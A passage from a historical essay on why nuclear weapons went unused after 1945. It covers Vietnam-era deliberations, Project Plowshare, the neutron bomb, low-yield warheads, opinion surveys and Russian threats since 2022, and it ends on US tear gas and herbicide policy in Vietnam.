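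Johnson's advisers mostly warned him against using nuclear weapons. George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote that the first nuclear shot would revive a latent sense of guilt in many Americans, and that "whether tactical or strategic, it makes no difference." The VVA Veteran, which quotes him, reports that he also feared Soviet and Chinese intervention. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015), a CIA study predicted "fundamental revulsion" that the United States had broken a 20-year taboo, and a wave of fear and anger among its allies.

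Four members of JASON, a group of academic scientists who advised the Pentagon, wrote the most detailed study after an overheard remark alarmed them. The Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today* recounts that in the spring of 1966 one of them, the physicist Freeman Dyson, heard a senior Pentagon official say that it might be good "to toss in a nuke from time to time," to keep the other side guessing. In an interview with Web of Stories, Dyson connected the idea with Maxwell Taylor, the former Army chief of staff, and said he did not know whether Taylor was serious. He hoped that a report would strengthen the case against the idea.

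Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967), in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, tried to argue on military grounds alone. They assumed that the United States would hit only military targets and avoid civilian casualties as far as practicable, the condition Eisenhower set in 1955.

They found that the main difficulty was finding the enemy. In war games, each nuclear strike on troops had caused about 100 casualties, but only because the games put large forces into intense battles within days. In Vietnam, soldiers moved in small groups under forest cover. In one field exercise, a two-seat plane flew eight sorties over targets that included an infantry company and a tank company, and the crew spotted none of them. Nuclear explosions could block forest trails by knocking trees across them, but the enemy could cut new trails in a month or two, and "a tree can only be blown down once." Even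 a barrier of fallout would not work for long without endangering civilians up to 200 miles away.

Dyson and colleagues found some targets suitable for nuclear weapons. They called airfields ideal and thought nuclear weapons could quickly disable North Vietnam's ten working ones. Bridges were also good targets, although an accurate conventional missile might work almost as well.

American forces were crowded into 14 bases with about 70 target areas. About 100 nuclear weapons supplied by the Soviet Union, each with a yield of 10 kilotons, could essentially destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam. Dyson later said more generally, in remarks that Dawn quotes, that the United States offers its likely adversaries much better nuclear targets than they offer it.

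The scientists had wanted to reach a negative answer, so their conclusion should be treated with some caution. Still, they set out their assumptions, and their doubts about targets match what American generals had said about Korea in 1953. In a few pages on politics, they cited the strategist Herman Kahn and wrote that everyone recognized a threshold between nuclear and non-nuclear weapons, "however rational or irrational the distinction" might be, and that crossing it could weaken the barriers to nuclear use everywhere. They expected the political effects of an American first use to be "uniformly bad."

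In 1968 the military drew up contingency plans, under the name Fracture Jaw, for using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Johnson shut the planning down. An article in War on the Rocks, based on files from Johnson's presidential library, examines how far Pentagon and White House officials let the preparations go without his full knowledge. Rusk later wrote that the government never seriously considered using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, which may be true of him and Johnson but is not true of the armed forces.

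Richard Nixon, who took office in January 1969, was a harder test of the norm. He had called tactical atomic explosives conventional in 1955, and he believed that nuclear threats had ended the Korean War. In 1969 he and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, used negotiations with Moscow to try to convince North Vietnam that Nixon was unpredictable enough to use nuclear weapons, but they failed. A review from CISSM, a security studies center at the University of Maryland, ranks this attempt very low as a nuclear danger, far below the options that Johnson's government had studied and rejected.

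Green Left's *Nixon: 'Nuke Vietnam'* reports that on April 25, 1972, while discussing how to escalate the bombing, Nixon told Kissinger, "I'd rather use the nuclear bomb." Kissinger replied that this would be too much, and Nixon said he just wanted Kissinger to think big. The Independent's *Nixon wanted to drop nuclear bomb on Vietnam* leaves open whether Nixon was serious or trying to provoke Kissinger. Tannenwald thinks he was bluffing, and that both men knew other people's beliefs constrained them, whether or not they shared those beliefs.

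### What countries without the bomb got in return

In the same years, the non-nuclear countries were bargaining for limits on use. Mexico proposed a zone free of nuclear weapons in Latin America, and when the United States joined the arrangement, it accepted for the first time a legal restriction on its right to use nuclear weapons. Tannenwald dates this to 1967.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. Five could keep theirs for the time being and prepare to use them, but were supposed to work toward disarmament. Many of the countries giving up this right wanted a promise that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them. American arms control officials favored meeting part of this demand, partly to get more signatures and partly to avoid a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, which they liked less. The United States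 and other nuclear powers gave assurances to non-nuclear members of the treaty in 1978.

The United States never fully accepted these limits, and did so partly for tactical reasons. Still, Dulles had wanted to remove the taboo in 1953, and fifteen years later American officials were negotiating over how much of it to put in writing.

### Taboo, tradition, focal point or fear

Scholars disagree about what produced this restraint. The simplest explanation is that nuclear weapons were dangerous to use against a country that could retaliate and of little use against any other. In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (Larkin and Goddard 2025), the political scientist Stacie Goddard contrasts this view, which rests on fear and self-preservation, with one that rests on shame and guilt. Realists, who explain state behavior mainly by power and interest, would add that prudent behavior needs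 no moral norm to explain it.

Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. She thinks this belief is both a cause and a result of the record of non-use. She says the taboo developed in four ways. Protest movements put pressure on governments. Some governments, such as the Soviet Union's, tried to discredit weapons that gave a rival an advantage. Individual leaders held back from using the weapons, some from conscience and others because they doubted the weapons' military value. And the longer governments went without using the weapons, for whatever reason, the more strongly people felt that there was an obligation not to use them.

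T. V. Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, accepts much of her history but not the word "taboo." He objects that a real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states have plans for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. He prefers the term "tradition of non-use." In his account, leaders deterred themselves because they saw how horrible the effects would be and expected a user's reputation to suffer. He thinks this tradition only partly explains the restraint, and that governments could abandon it if their circumstances changed enough. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, also calls it a tradition, and attributes it to material interests and worry about setting a precedent.

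One violation can easily break a tradition, while a taboo can survive many, as the taboo on incest does. The two sides should therefore disagree about what would happen after a nuclear attack, but Tannenwald's view is fairly close to Sagan's. She argues that other countries might respond by condemning the attack and strengthening the prohibition, but she concedes that even a limited use might fatally damage it, because the world has few governments and all of them would be watching.

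Schelling explains the norm with an idea from bargaining, the focal point, which is a solution that people settle on without an agreement because each expects the others to notice it too. He gives an example from the Korean War, when American aircraft did not bomb air bases in China. The unspoken rule was that Chinese bombing raids had to come from North Korea, so Chinese planes from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. Both sides could see the border and could tell when someone had crossed it. "No nuclear weapons" is a similarly clear line, but "only small nuclear weapons" is not, because nobody knows which weapons count as small.

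### The cases each explanation finds hard

Deterrence does not easily explain why nuclear states held back in wars against countries that could not strike back. Tannenwald's *Nuclear weapons and the Vietnam War* (2009) calls Vietnam one of the strongest tests of the taboo, because the United States chose to lose a humiliating war to a small non-nuclear country rather than use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union later fought and lost in Afghanistan, and Schelling never heard any public discussion of whether it might use nuclear weapons there.

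These cases are not clean tests of deterrence. North Vietnam had nuclear-armed supporters, and Dyson and colleagues spent much of their study on what might happen if the Soviet Union supplied it with warheads. In 1953 Eisenhower worried about Soviet bombers over Japan. The 1982 Falklands War between Britain and Argentina is a better test, since Argentina had neither the bomb nor a nuclear protector. But Britain won with conventional forces, so it had little reason to consider using nuclear weapons.

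The other half of the realist explanation, poor military utility, fits Korea, Dien Bien Phu and most of the fighting in Vietnam, but not the Taiwan Strait in 1955. It also doesn't explain why the United States never used nuclear weapons on the ten North Vietnamese airfields that Dyson and colleagues considered ideal targets for them. Military utility also depends on what else a government has bought. McNamara's build-up of conventional forces made nuclear weapons less necessary, but he pursued it partly because he already thought nuclear weapons were unusable.

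The tradition that Paul and Sagan describe does not easily explain the early years. A precedent takes time to build up, yet Dulles was complaining of a taboo in February 1953, less than eight years after Nagasaki. Schelling does not recall anyone in 1950 arguing that the United States should stay out of nuclear war in Korea to cultivate a habit of non-use. But Tannenwald reports that in 1953 a new group of Joint Chiefs already worried that non-use in Korea had set a precedent. One war was apparently enough for people to start seeing non-use as a precedent, but something else must have made the bomb seem different before that.

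The armed forces prepared to use nuclear weapons throughout, which is awkward for the taboo explanation because people do not usually prepare for an act they consider unthinkable. Tannenwald answers that prohibitions develop gradually and rule out more and more cases without ever becoming absolute. She also grants that Eisenhower and Dulles never shared the taboo and only adapted to it. That makes her account more believable but harder to distinguish from Paul's, because a leader who obeys a moral rule only to avoid other people's anger is behaving much as Paul would expect. The moral belief still matters in her account, but the public and the allies hold it rather than these leaders.

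The norm also grew against Washington's declared wishes, which is hard to explain if strong countries make the rules. The United States, the strongest country in the world, spent most of a decade trying and failing to persuade others that nuclear weapons were ordinary. A realist can reply that another strong country, the Soviet Union, got its way. It had larger conventional forces in Europe, so a rule against nuclear use would have constrained it less than NATO. Tannenwald accepts that Soviet propaganda mattered, but thinks American officials could have dismissed it if protesters and developing countries had not been saying similar things. This seems right for the 1950s. Power politics explains more from the 1960s, because once each side could destroy the other, Washington had its own reasons to want a clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

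Schelling's account also has difficulty explaining the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. A focal point works only if people already see it, and the difference between a nuclear warhead with a 10-ton yield and 10 tons of TNT is less obvious than a river. Schelling can explain why the line held once it existed, but explaining how people came to see it requires Truman's custody rules, the UN's category of weapons of mass destruction, and fallout.

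### How much the separate category mattered

The history can also help answer the narrower question of how much of the restraint came from people seeing nuclear weapons as a separate category. One way is to ask whether each objection to using them would have applied to a non-nuclear bomb that did the same damage.

Doubts about finding targets would have applied equally to conventional weapons, and these doubts were the main reason against nuclear use in Korea and at Dien Bien Phu. But allies would have reacted quite differently to nuclear weapons. Dyson and colleagues estimated that a nuclear version of Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign against North Vietnam, would need about 3,000 tactical weapons a year, each equivalent to roughly 12 conventional attack sorties. That implies about 36,000 sorties a year. America's allies were tolerating conventional bombing on roughly that scale,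 yet the scientists thought that nuclear use might lead Japan to renounce its treaty obligations.

Three thousand nuclear explosions would also have spread a great deal of radiation, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of the category. A single small weapon exploding in the air over an isolated airfield is a fairer case, because it would produce little local fallout and might kill few civilians. Ball said the size of the first weapon made no difference, and Johnson's argument in Detroit implied much the same. They were predicting how others would react and could have been wrong, but presidents had to base their decisions on such predictions.

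The category thus connected the smallest nuclear weapons to the fear of the largest. People in the 1950s had good reason to fear hydrogen bombs and fallout from megaton tests. Dulles hoped this fear would not count against firing an atomic shell at a column of tanks, and it didn't have to. It did because people thought of the shell and the hydrogen bomb as the same kind of thing, and because they doubted that a war that began with atomic shells would end before anyone used hydrogen bombs.

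How far this alone would have restrained a president is uncertain. There is no case of a president refusing to use nuclear weapons despite having a good target, an urgent need and little fear of retaliation. Eisenhower had the targets in the Taiwan Strait in 1955, but the Chinese assault never came. Johnson and Nixon had the need in Vietnam, but few good targets and some reason to fear Moscow's response. The category probably changed some close decisions, such as the one to leave those airfields alone. It mattered more over the long run, because it gave McNamara a reason to buy forces that let later presidents fight without nuclear weapons.

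### If Eisenhower had come before Truman

Tannenwald suggests that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently, "or not at all." On this account, Truman's choices in the first years set the bomb apart from other weapons before anyone could make it an ordinary weapon.

This view has some merit. Truman kept the bombs in civilian custody and did not use them when Chinese armies drove the UN forces back in the winter of 1950. A president who saw the bomb as simply another weapon, as Eisenhower did, might have given the military complete bombs earlier and pressed harder for targets.

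But the stockpile was still small in 1950, and the generals would have had the same doubts about targets in Korea under any president. Eisenhower was also more cautious than he sounded, since he went through four crises without authorizing nuclear use. Much of what built the norm, including the protest movement and the testing moratorium, came while he was in office and against his wishes. The Franck Report had compared the bomb to poison gas before Truman made any of these choices.

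The Joint Chiefs' worry about the Korean precedent is some evidence that officials in the early 1950s held back because of Truman's rules and example, which would support Tannenwald's suggestion. In most of the surviving minutes, though, Eisenhower's officials talk about allies, public opinion and the Soviet Union, and hardly mention Truman. Truman may have influenced them indirectly, by shaping what the public and the allies believed, but that is hard to show.

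A norm would probably have emerged without Truman, because fallout from hydrogen bomb tests would still have frightened people. It might have come later, after a nuclear attack in Korea. Schelling thought such an attack could have strengthened the prohibition by repeating the horror of Hiroshima, or made nuclear weapons seem acceptable by proving them effective, and he did not claim to know which.

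## Later tests of the nuclear line, from construction blasts to opinion surveys

In June 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission announced Project Plowshare, a program to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering. Its chief promoter was Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb and who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. "If your mountain is not in the right place," he said, "drop us a card." The program's supporters compared the bomb with dynamite rather than with artillery. Builders already blasted rock to make canals and roads, and a nuclear device offered far more explosive power for the money. *Pernicious Ideas in World Politics* (Barletta, 2001) gives the commission's planning prices as about $350,000 for a 10-kiloton device and $600,000 for a 2-megaton one, or 200 times the energy for less than twice the price.

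In Barletta's account, another of the laboratory's motives was to keep testing. During the moratorium that began in 1958, Teller argued that any agreement with Moscow should exempt peaceful explosions. Soviet officials replied that nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test without inspecting the device, which neither side would allow. Barletta quotes a secret American history of the period that conceded it would be "very simple to conduct weapons tests under the guise of Plowshare."

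### Digging with hydrogen bombs

The first project the commission seriously considered was Chariot, a harbor at Cape Thompson on Alaska's northwest coast. In 1960 Teller described a version with four 100-kiloton bombs and two 1-megaton bombs, according to Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024), a magazine history of the program. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* records a smaller plan from that November, with one 200-kiloton explosion and four of 20 kilotons. The total energy of the smaller plan was still nearly nineteen times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

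People in nearby Inupiat communities pointed out that ice would close the harbor for nine months a year, and that the coal it was supposed to ship was far away and accessible only by dog team. They and their allies persuaded the commission to pay University of Alaska scientists to study the area. The scientists found that the local people already had alarmingly high levels of radioactivity in their bodies. Lichen captured fallout from distant nuclear tests, caribou ate the lichen, and people ate the caribou. By 1962 the opposition had put Chariot on indefinite hold.

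That July the commission tried nuclear digging in Nevada, in a test called Sedan. A buried 104-kiloton device moved about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater 330 feet deep and 1,280 feet across. The excavation worked, but the ground didn't trap as much of the radioactivity as planned, and two plumes of dust rose from the site. Winds carried detectable fallout as far as Illinois, and radioactive iodine, a hazard that dynamite doesn't create, turned up in milk in Utah.

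Plowshare's planners later tried to release natural gas by shattering deep rock with nuclear explosions. Three tests between 1967 and 1973 cracked the rock but contaminated the gas. The government had spent about $82 million on this work by 1974, and the U.S. Department of Energy reports an estimate that 25 years of gas production would recover only 15 to 40 percent of that money. Meanwhile, engineers were developing ways to fracture rock with pressurized fluid. Plowshare had built no harbors or canals when it ended in the mid-1970s, after 27 tests.

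Schelling thought the decisive argument against peaceful nuclear explosions was that they would accustom the world to nuclear explosions and so weaken the inhibition against nuclear weapons. Arms controllers may have seen it that way, but the official records give more practical reasons for ending the projects: they were expensive, the public disliked them and Congress was unlikely to pay. *The Nuclear Testing Program*, a chapter on the history of American testing, attributes the end to the public's refusal to accept any level of radioactivity. The commission admitted in a final report, quoted by Distillations, that "the whole concept tends to appall people." The program lost money and spoiled its own product, so it would probably have failed even if nobody had cared about the firebreak.

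Schelling gives a better example, a 1970s proposal to generate electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam. The scheme was supposed to be ecologically clean, but the arms controllers and energy analysts Schelling knew all dismissed it without argument. As far as he could tell, they felt that even "good" nuclear explosions were bad, and that people should keep thinking so.

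Plowshare had more influence abroad. Its promoters held conferences, invited foreign guests to tests and suggested sites in at least twenty countries. Barletta argues that officials in India and South Africa then used the idea of peaceful explosives to begin what became nuclear weapons programs. India described its first nuclear test, in 1974, as a peaceful explosion. Both governments had their own reasons for wanting a bomb and might have built one anyway. But the American argument that a nuclear explosive was an engineering tool gave them a respectable way to start and let supporters and opponents of a bomb work on the same device while disagreeing about its purpose.

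### The neutron bomb

Unlike Plowshare's supporters, who had offered a bigger explosion than dynamite could provide, supporters of the neutron bomb offered a smaller one than existing nuclear weapons produced. Biddle (1981) explains in *Neutron Bomb* that blast and heat make up about 85 percent of the energy released by a fission weapon, and immediate radiation only about 5 percent. A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb that releases much more of its energy as neutrons, which pass through armor. A 1-kiloton neutron bomb would be about as effective against tank crews as a 10-kiloton fission weapon.

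The neutron bomb released about 65 percent of its energy as blast and heat, so newspapers were wrong to describe it as a weapon that killed people and left buildings standing. It would do less damage than the warhead it replaced, but it would still badly damage most buildings near the explosion.

The idea dated from 1958, and McNamara had turned it down in 1965. Tannenwald quotes his reasoning in *The Great Unraveling*. McNamara accepted that such weapons might be militarily useful, but he did not want the United States to buy them just to erase "the distinction between nuclear and nonnuclear warfare." In the mid-1970s the Pentagon revived the idea for its missiles and artillery in Europe, where the existing nuclear warheads were old and would devastate the territory they were meant to protect.

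On June 6, 1977, The Washington Post reported that the government was about to start producing a "killer warhead." Officials had regarded the warhead as a routine update. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that without the Post's articles the warheads "would have been deployed and nobody would have noticed." *The Neutron Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2017) quotes this remark and describes it as probably right.

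In his first public defense of the neutron bomb, President Jimmy Carter said that it was "not a new concept at all, not a new weapon," and that it would cause much less destruction if NATO ever had to fight with nuclear weapons on allied soil (Carter, 1977, *The President's News Conference*). When a reporter asked whether a cleaner weapon might make war more likely, Carter avoided the question, but he guessed that any first use of atomic weapons could quickly bring uncontrolled escalation and possibly "a worldwide holocaust." This weakened his case, because limiting the damage from the first weapon matters much less if its use is likely to lead to such escalation.

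Supporters thought the bomb would make that first shot unnecessary. Soviet leaders might doubt that NATO would wreck West Germany to save it, but they could believe that NATO would fire a weapon that mostly killed tank crews. Samuel Stratton, a Democratic congressman from New York, argued that the best way to avoid nuclear war is to be ready to fight one. In an oral history published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories, one former official recalls that the aim was to make nuclear weapons "more usable on a tactical basis." He also calls it "a very humane exercise"; the bomb was supposed to be more usable because it was more humane.

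The Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense* (1978) summarizes opponents' claim that a weapon this controllable would invite early use and lead to retaliation and escalation. Schelling calls the firebreak argument "surely valid, whether or not it deserved to be decisive." General Niles Fulwyler, the Army's chief of nuclear policy, disagreed, telling Biddle that the neutron bomb was "nothing more than part of a continual process of modernization" and that the type of nuclear weapon would not make it easier for any president to order its use.

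There was also the practical objection that Soviet commanders could spread out their tanks, and NATO would then need more bombs. Computer war games at Livermore suggested that stopping one armored division would take 10 to 40 fission warheads, or about half as many neutron warheads, which could still mean twenty nuclear explosions. The 1955 exercise over West Germany had exposed the same weakness in the case for small weapons.

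American opinion turned against the neutron bomb during the controversy. In August 1977 polls showed 44 percent in favor of building it and 37 percent against, but by 1978 opponents had reached 47 percent. Carter wanted European governments to ask for the weapon publicly before he produced it, but they wanted him to decide first. Negotiators reached a compromise in March 1978, which Carter rejected because he thought the European commitment was too vague. On April 7 he deferred production but left open the option of adding the neutron components later, depending on Soviet restraint (Carter, 1978, *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*).

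The United States rejected the neutron bomb only partly because it seemed too usable, though people often give that as the reason. Viola (2015), in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, concludes from declassified documents that Carter thought the political disadvantages outweighed the military advantages. The immediate quarrel was about which government would take the blame. There would have been little blame to take if the public had seen the weapon as Brown's officials did. The public did not, in large part because people feared it would make nuclear war easier. They were also disgusted by a bomb that seemed designed to put property before people, though this disgust rested on a misunderstanding.

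President Ronald Reagan ordered production of neutron weapons in 1981 despite the earlier rejection, and an attempt in the House of Representatives to remove the money failed by 293 votes to 88. Reagan kept the warheads in storage in the United States, so the European governments did not have to accept them. The US government destroyed its last nuclear artillery shell, a type designed as a neutron weapon, in 2003.

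### Smaller warheads return

In 1993 Congress banned research that could lead to new nuclear weapons with yields below 5 kilotons, but it repealed the ban ten years later. In February 2018 the Trump administration proposed a low-yield warhead for submarine-launched missiles in its Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy. The resulting warhead, the W76-2, is a modified version of an existing one. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists estimate its yield at about 5 kilotons, compared with roughly 90 for the standard version. The Navy first sent it to sea in late 2019.

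"Low-yield" is relative here. Five kilotons is a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and 500 times that of the Davy Crockett at its lowest setting.

The Pentagon argued that an American president with only large warheads on submarines might do nothing if Russia used one small nuclear weapon to end a war it was losing, and that Russian planners might count on this. The United States already had low-yield bombs, but aircraft had to carry them through Russian air defenses. According to the review, a low-yield warhead launched from a submarine would close an apparent gap and so make nuclear use less likely. Dulles had similar worries about credibility.

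The moral case for such weapons is also old. Tannenwald quotes a National Security Council planning paper of May 1953, which held that the atomic weapon "differs only in degree from other weapons" and should be judged on the same basis. She finds this reasoning behind efforts to develop smaller weapons in the 1970s, in the 1990s, and under President Barack Obama. Obama's administration required nuclear plans to follow the law of war and developed the B61-12, a more accurate bomb with an adjustable yield. James Miller, a Pentagon official who helped plan these upgrades, thought that preparing to spare civilians in a nuclear war was both a "more credible" threat and more ethical. The goal is hard to object to, and someone who opposes a 5-kiloton warhead but accepts a 90-kiloton one on the same missile has to explain why the larger one is better.

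The usual explanation is that nobody would be tempted to fire the larger one first. Tannenwald calls this a paradox, because making a nuclear weapon more ethical also makes it more usable. Critics of the W76-2 also pointed out that a Russian radar operator who saw a missile rising from an American submarine could not tell whether it carried one small warhead or several large ones, and Russia might respond before finding out. This objection seems stronger than the one about temptation, since it does not depend on guessing how a future president would feel.

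In the interview with Larkin and Goddard, Stacie Goddard describes a view that makes both cases look less important. If leaders fear that any nuclear use could escalate to full-scale war, they will not use precise weapons either, so developing them should not matter much. Kennedy seems to have held this view. He told a meeting on NATO policy in December 1962 that anyone who resorts to nuclear weapons "moves into a whole new world." Goddard says nobody knows how the new weapons will affect nuclear non-use.

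Joe Biden opposed the W76-2 as a candidate and kept it as president, so the warhead outlasted a change of party.

### What survey respondents choose

Political scientists have tried to measure how strongly ordinary people object to nuclear use by asking them about an imaginary crisis. The researchers randomly assign people to read versions that differ in one detail, so a difference between the groups' answers shows the effect of that detail.

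In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a sample of Americans to read a mock news story about al-Qaeda building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria. The president could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear weapons, and the story gave the military's estimate of each strike's chance of success. Fewer than one in five respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90 percent chance, but about half did when the conventional strike had only a 45 percent chance. More respondents were willing to approve of a nuclear strike the president had already carried out than to choose one themselves.

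Most of these respondents had a mild preference against nuclear use, and many dropped it when nuclear weapons offered a better chance of success. Those who still objected mainly feared that American use would set a precedent for others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. These results fit the idea of a tradition of non-use better than the idea of a taboo, which would make nuclear use unthinkable.

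*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) tested a harder choice. In its story, Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can push on to Tehran and lose an estimated 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to try to shock Iran into surrender. Sagan and Valentino varied the number of Iranian civilians the bombing would kill, and in one version conventional bombs killed the same number instead.

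| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Share preferring the attack to the ground war |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | about 56 percent |
| Nuclear | 2 million | about 48 percent |
| Conventional | 100,000 | about 67 percent |

Multiplying the civilian deaths by twenty reduced support by only about eight percentage points. Even in the version with two million deaths, almost 60 percent said they would approve if the president ordered the strike. So for many respondents, the prospect of saving American soldiers outweighed other concerns, including the legal protection of civilians.

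The comparison between nuclear and conventional bombs is the most useful part of the experiment for the continuity argument. With deaths held equal, about 11 percentage points fewer people chose the nuclear attack than the conventional one. That gap is a rough measure of how much the American public treats nuclear weapons as a separate category. It is real but small, and a majority still chose the nuclear attack.

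*Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino 2022) reports related experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. In all four countries, many people were willing to support nuclear strikes that promised a military advantage, and to accept large numbers of foreign civilian deaths.

Later work suggests that the answers depend heavily on what people are thinking about when they choose. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated the Mashhad experiment and found less support for the bombing when they first prompted respondents to think about the law or ethics of killing civilians. Colleen Larkin, discussing her 2025 article with Goddard, similarly concludes from the research that reminding people of international law seems to make them think more about humanitarian concerns, so moral and practical reasons compete in the same person's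 mind. A survey that offers only a costly invasion or a nuclear bomb leaves out many of the considerations that cabinet members would raise in a meeting.

The surveys are limited evidence of how leaders would act because the respondents, unlike presidents, did not have to keep an alliance together or worry about their place in history. Truman held back in Korea even when most Americans supported using atomic weapons there. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) offers some direct evidence about officials. Pauly examined records of American government war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and experts who played were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. War games also differ from real war, but the players had to deal with an opponent who could respond.

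The surveys weaken one explanation of restraint. Tannenwald argues that leaders who did not personally share the taboo held back because the public shared it. If Americans held the taboo in the 1960s, they seem to hold it much less now. A president who used a nuclear weapon to save American troops might face outrage abroad but approval from most voters at home, at least in the first days.

### The norm since 2022

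President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert three days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022. That September, as his army lost ground, he promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and added that this was not a bluff. A few days later, when he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, he said that the United States had created a precedent by bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

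Putin comes close to a continuity argument in his remark about precedent, since he presents nuclear use as something great powers have already done. Otherwise he has not tried, as Dulles did, to persuade people that nuclear weapons are like other munitions, and his threats would be less effective if people believed that.

Other governments responded quickly, including some that had refused to condemn the invasion. American officials warned Russia of catastrophic consequences. In early November Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Later that month the leaders' declaration of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, China and India, called both the use and the threat of use "inadmissible." China and India had little reason to please the United States, so their agreement is good evidence that the norm does not depend on American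 power. The declaration may have reinforced the norm against use, but Russia kept making threats afterwards, so it did not establish a norm against threats.

Nobody can be sure how close Russia came to using nuclear weapons in Ukraine. It faced the same practical difficulties that American planners found in Korea and Vietnam, since Ukrainian troops were spread along a very long front. It also risked Western retaliation and the loss of Chinese support. All of these pressures discouraged nuclear use, so the outcome cannot show which mattered most.

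Written commitments have weakened since then. In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a 1996 agreement to end all nuclear explosions that has never come into force. A year later Putin approved a new doctrine that widened the conditions for nuclear use. Under it, Russia would treat an attack by a non-nuclear country backed by a nuclear one as a joint attack by both, which is how Moscow sees Ukraine and its suppliers. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

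In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing after more than three decades. His energy secretary said within days that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, while Putin told his officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests. *From Hiroshima to Ukraine*, a November 2025 commentary in E-International Relations, warns that such announcements and the Russian threats make nuclear use easier to talk about, and also observes that non-use has held under severe strain. Both points seem right. T. V. Paul objected to the word "taboo" because governments openly discuss breaking it, and his objection is stronger now than when he made it.

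Nuclear and conventional weapons are also physically harder to tell apart. Tannenwald describes Russian cruise missiles that can carry either kind of warhead and fast American conventional weapons that an enemy might mistake for a nuclear strike. In November 2024 Russia fired a new nuclear-capable missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with no nuclear warheads on board. Russia notified the United States shortly before the launch, presumably so that Washington would not mistake it for a nuclear attack.

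## Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam: the same argument with another result

During the Vietnam War, American forces used tear gas and herbicides on a very large scale. Officials argued that police at home used tear gas and farmers used weed killer, so neither counted as chemical warfare. This continuity argument succeeded, although the one for small nuclear weapons had failed.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases." The United States had not ratified it, but *Norms, Military Utility, and the Use/Non-use of Weapons*, a study of American decisions in Vietnam, finds that officials accepted the ban as customary law and argued only that it did not cover tear gas and herbicides. According to *The Military Value and Political Implications of the Use of Riot Control*, a paper from around 1970, American forces had used no gas of any kind in combat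 in the Second World War or in Korea. Commanders in Korea occasionally asked for tear gas but never got permission.

### A chemical to use "respectably"

The search for an exception began under Eisenhower. On February 18, 1960, the Pentagon briefed his advisers on chemicals and germs that would disable people temporarily. The National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 435th NSC Meeting* (1960) describes two imagined operations. In one, bombers would infect part of northern Laos with a form of encephalitis so that parachutists could seize the area three days later. In the other, helicopters would spread tear gas over a mob at the Panama Canal.

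Defense Secretary Thomas Gates wondered whether these weapons belonged in the same category as atomic weapons, which only the president could release. Existing policy already put them in that category. Eisenhower thought that using them humanely was a splendid idea, but he expected an enemy to reply with lethal gas. Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, said that soldiers had no protection against bullets either. Eisenhower, who had compared nuclear weapons to a bullet five years earlier, answered that chemical and biological weapons were considerably less discriminating than a bullet.

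George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, observed that the whole world accepted tear gas in police work. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, said the government should liken its other incapacitating agents to tear gas, because it needed an agent it "could use respectably."

Officials soon treated tear gas separately. In July, Gerard Smith's *Memorandum From Smith (S/P) to Herter* advised the secretary of state to agree that the armed forces could use riot control agents "in appropriate military operations" without the president's prior approval. That year's national security policy made the same exception.

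### Weed killer

The decision to use herbicides did go to the president. In November 1961 Walt Rostow, a White House adviser, told Kennedy that he would have to decide on using weed killer in Vietnam "because this is a kind of chemical warfare." The next day U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, advised Rusk to avoid that phrase and any connection with the Army's Chemical Corps, and to talk about "weed killers" instead. Rusk then assured Kennedy that using defoliants, which strip leaves from plants, broke no rule of international law, and noted that the British had sprayed crops in Malaya.

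The planners did not entirely trust the comparison with farming. Neilson (1961), in *Use of Defoliants in Viet-Nam*, an internal U.S. Information Agency memorandum, reports that they planned to use unmarked aircraft flown by "civilians," precautions that crop spraying would not normally need.

Kennedy's order of November 30, 1961, *Defoliant Operations in Vietnam*, approved a "selective and carefully controlled" program that would start by clearing the sides of important roads. Destroying crops troubled more people. Edward Murrow, the head of the U.S. Information Agency, began his August 1962 memorandum *Defoliation* by conceding that if herbicides would decide the war, "then we must use them." But he objected that Americans had a tradition of not using food as a weapon, and he thought chemical warfare aroused feelings at least as intense as nuclear warfare did.

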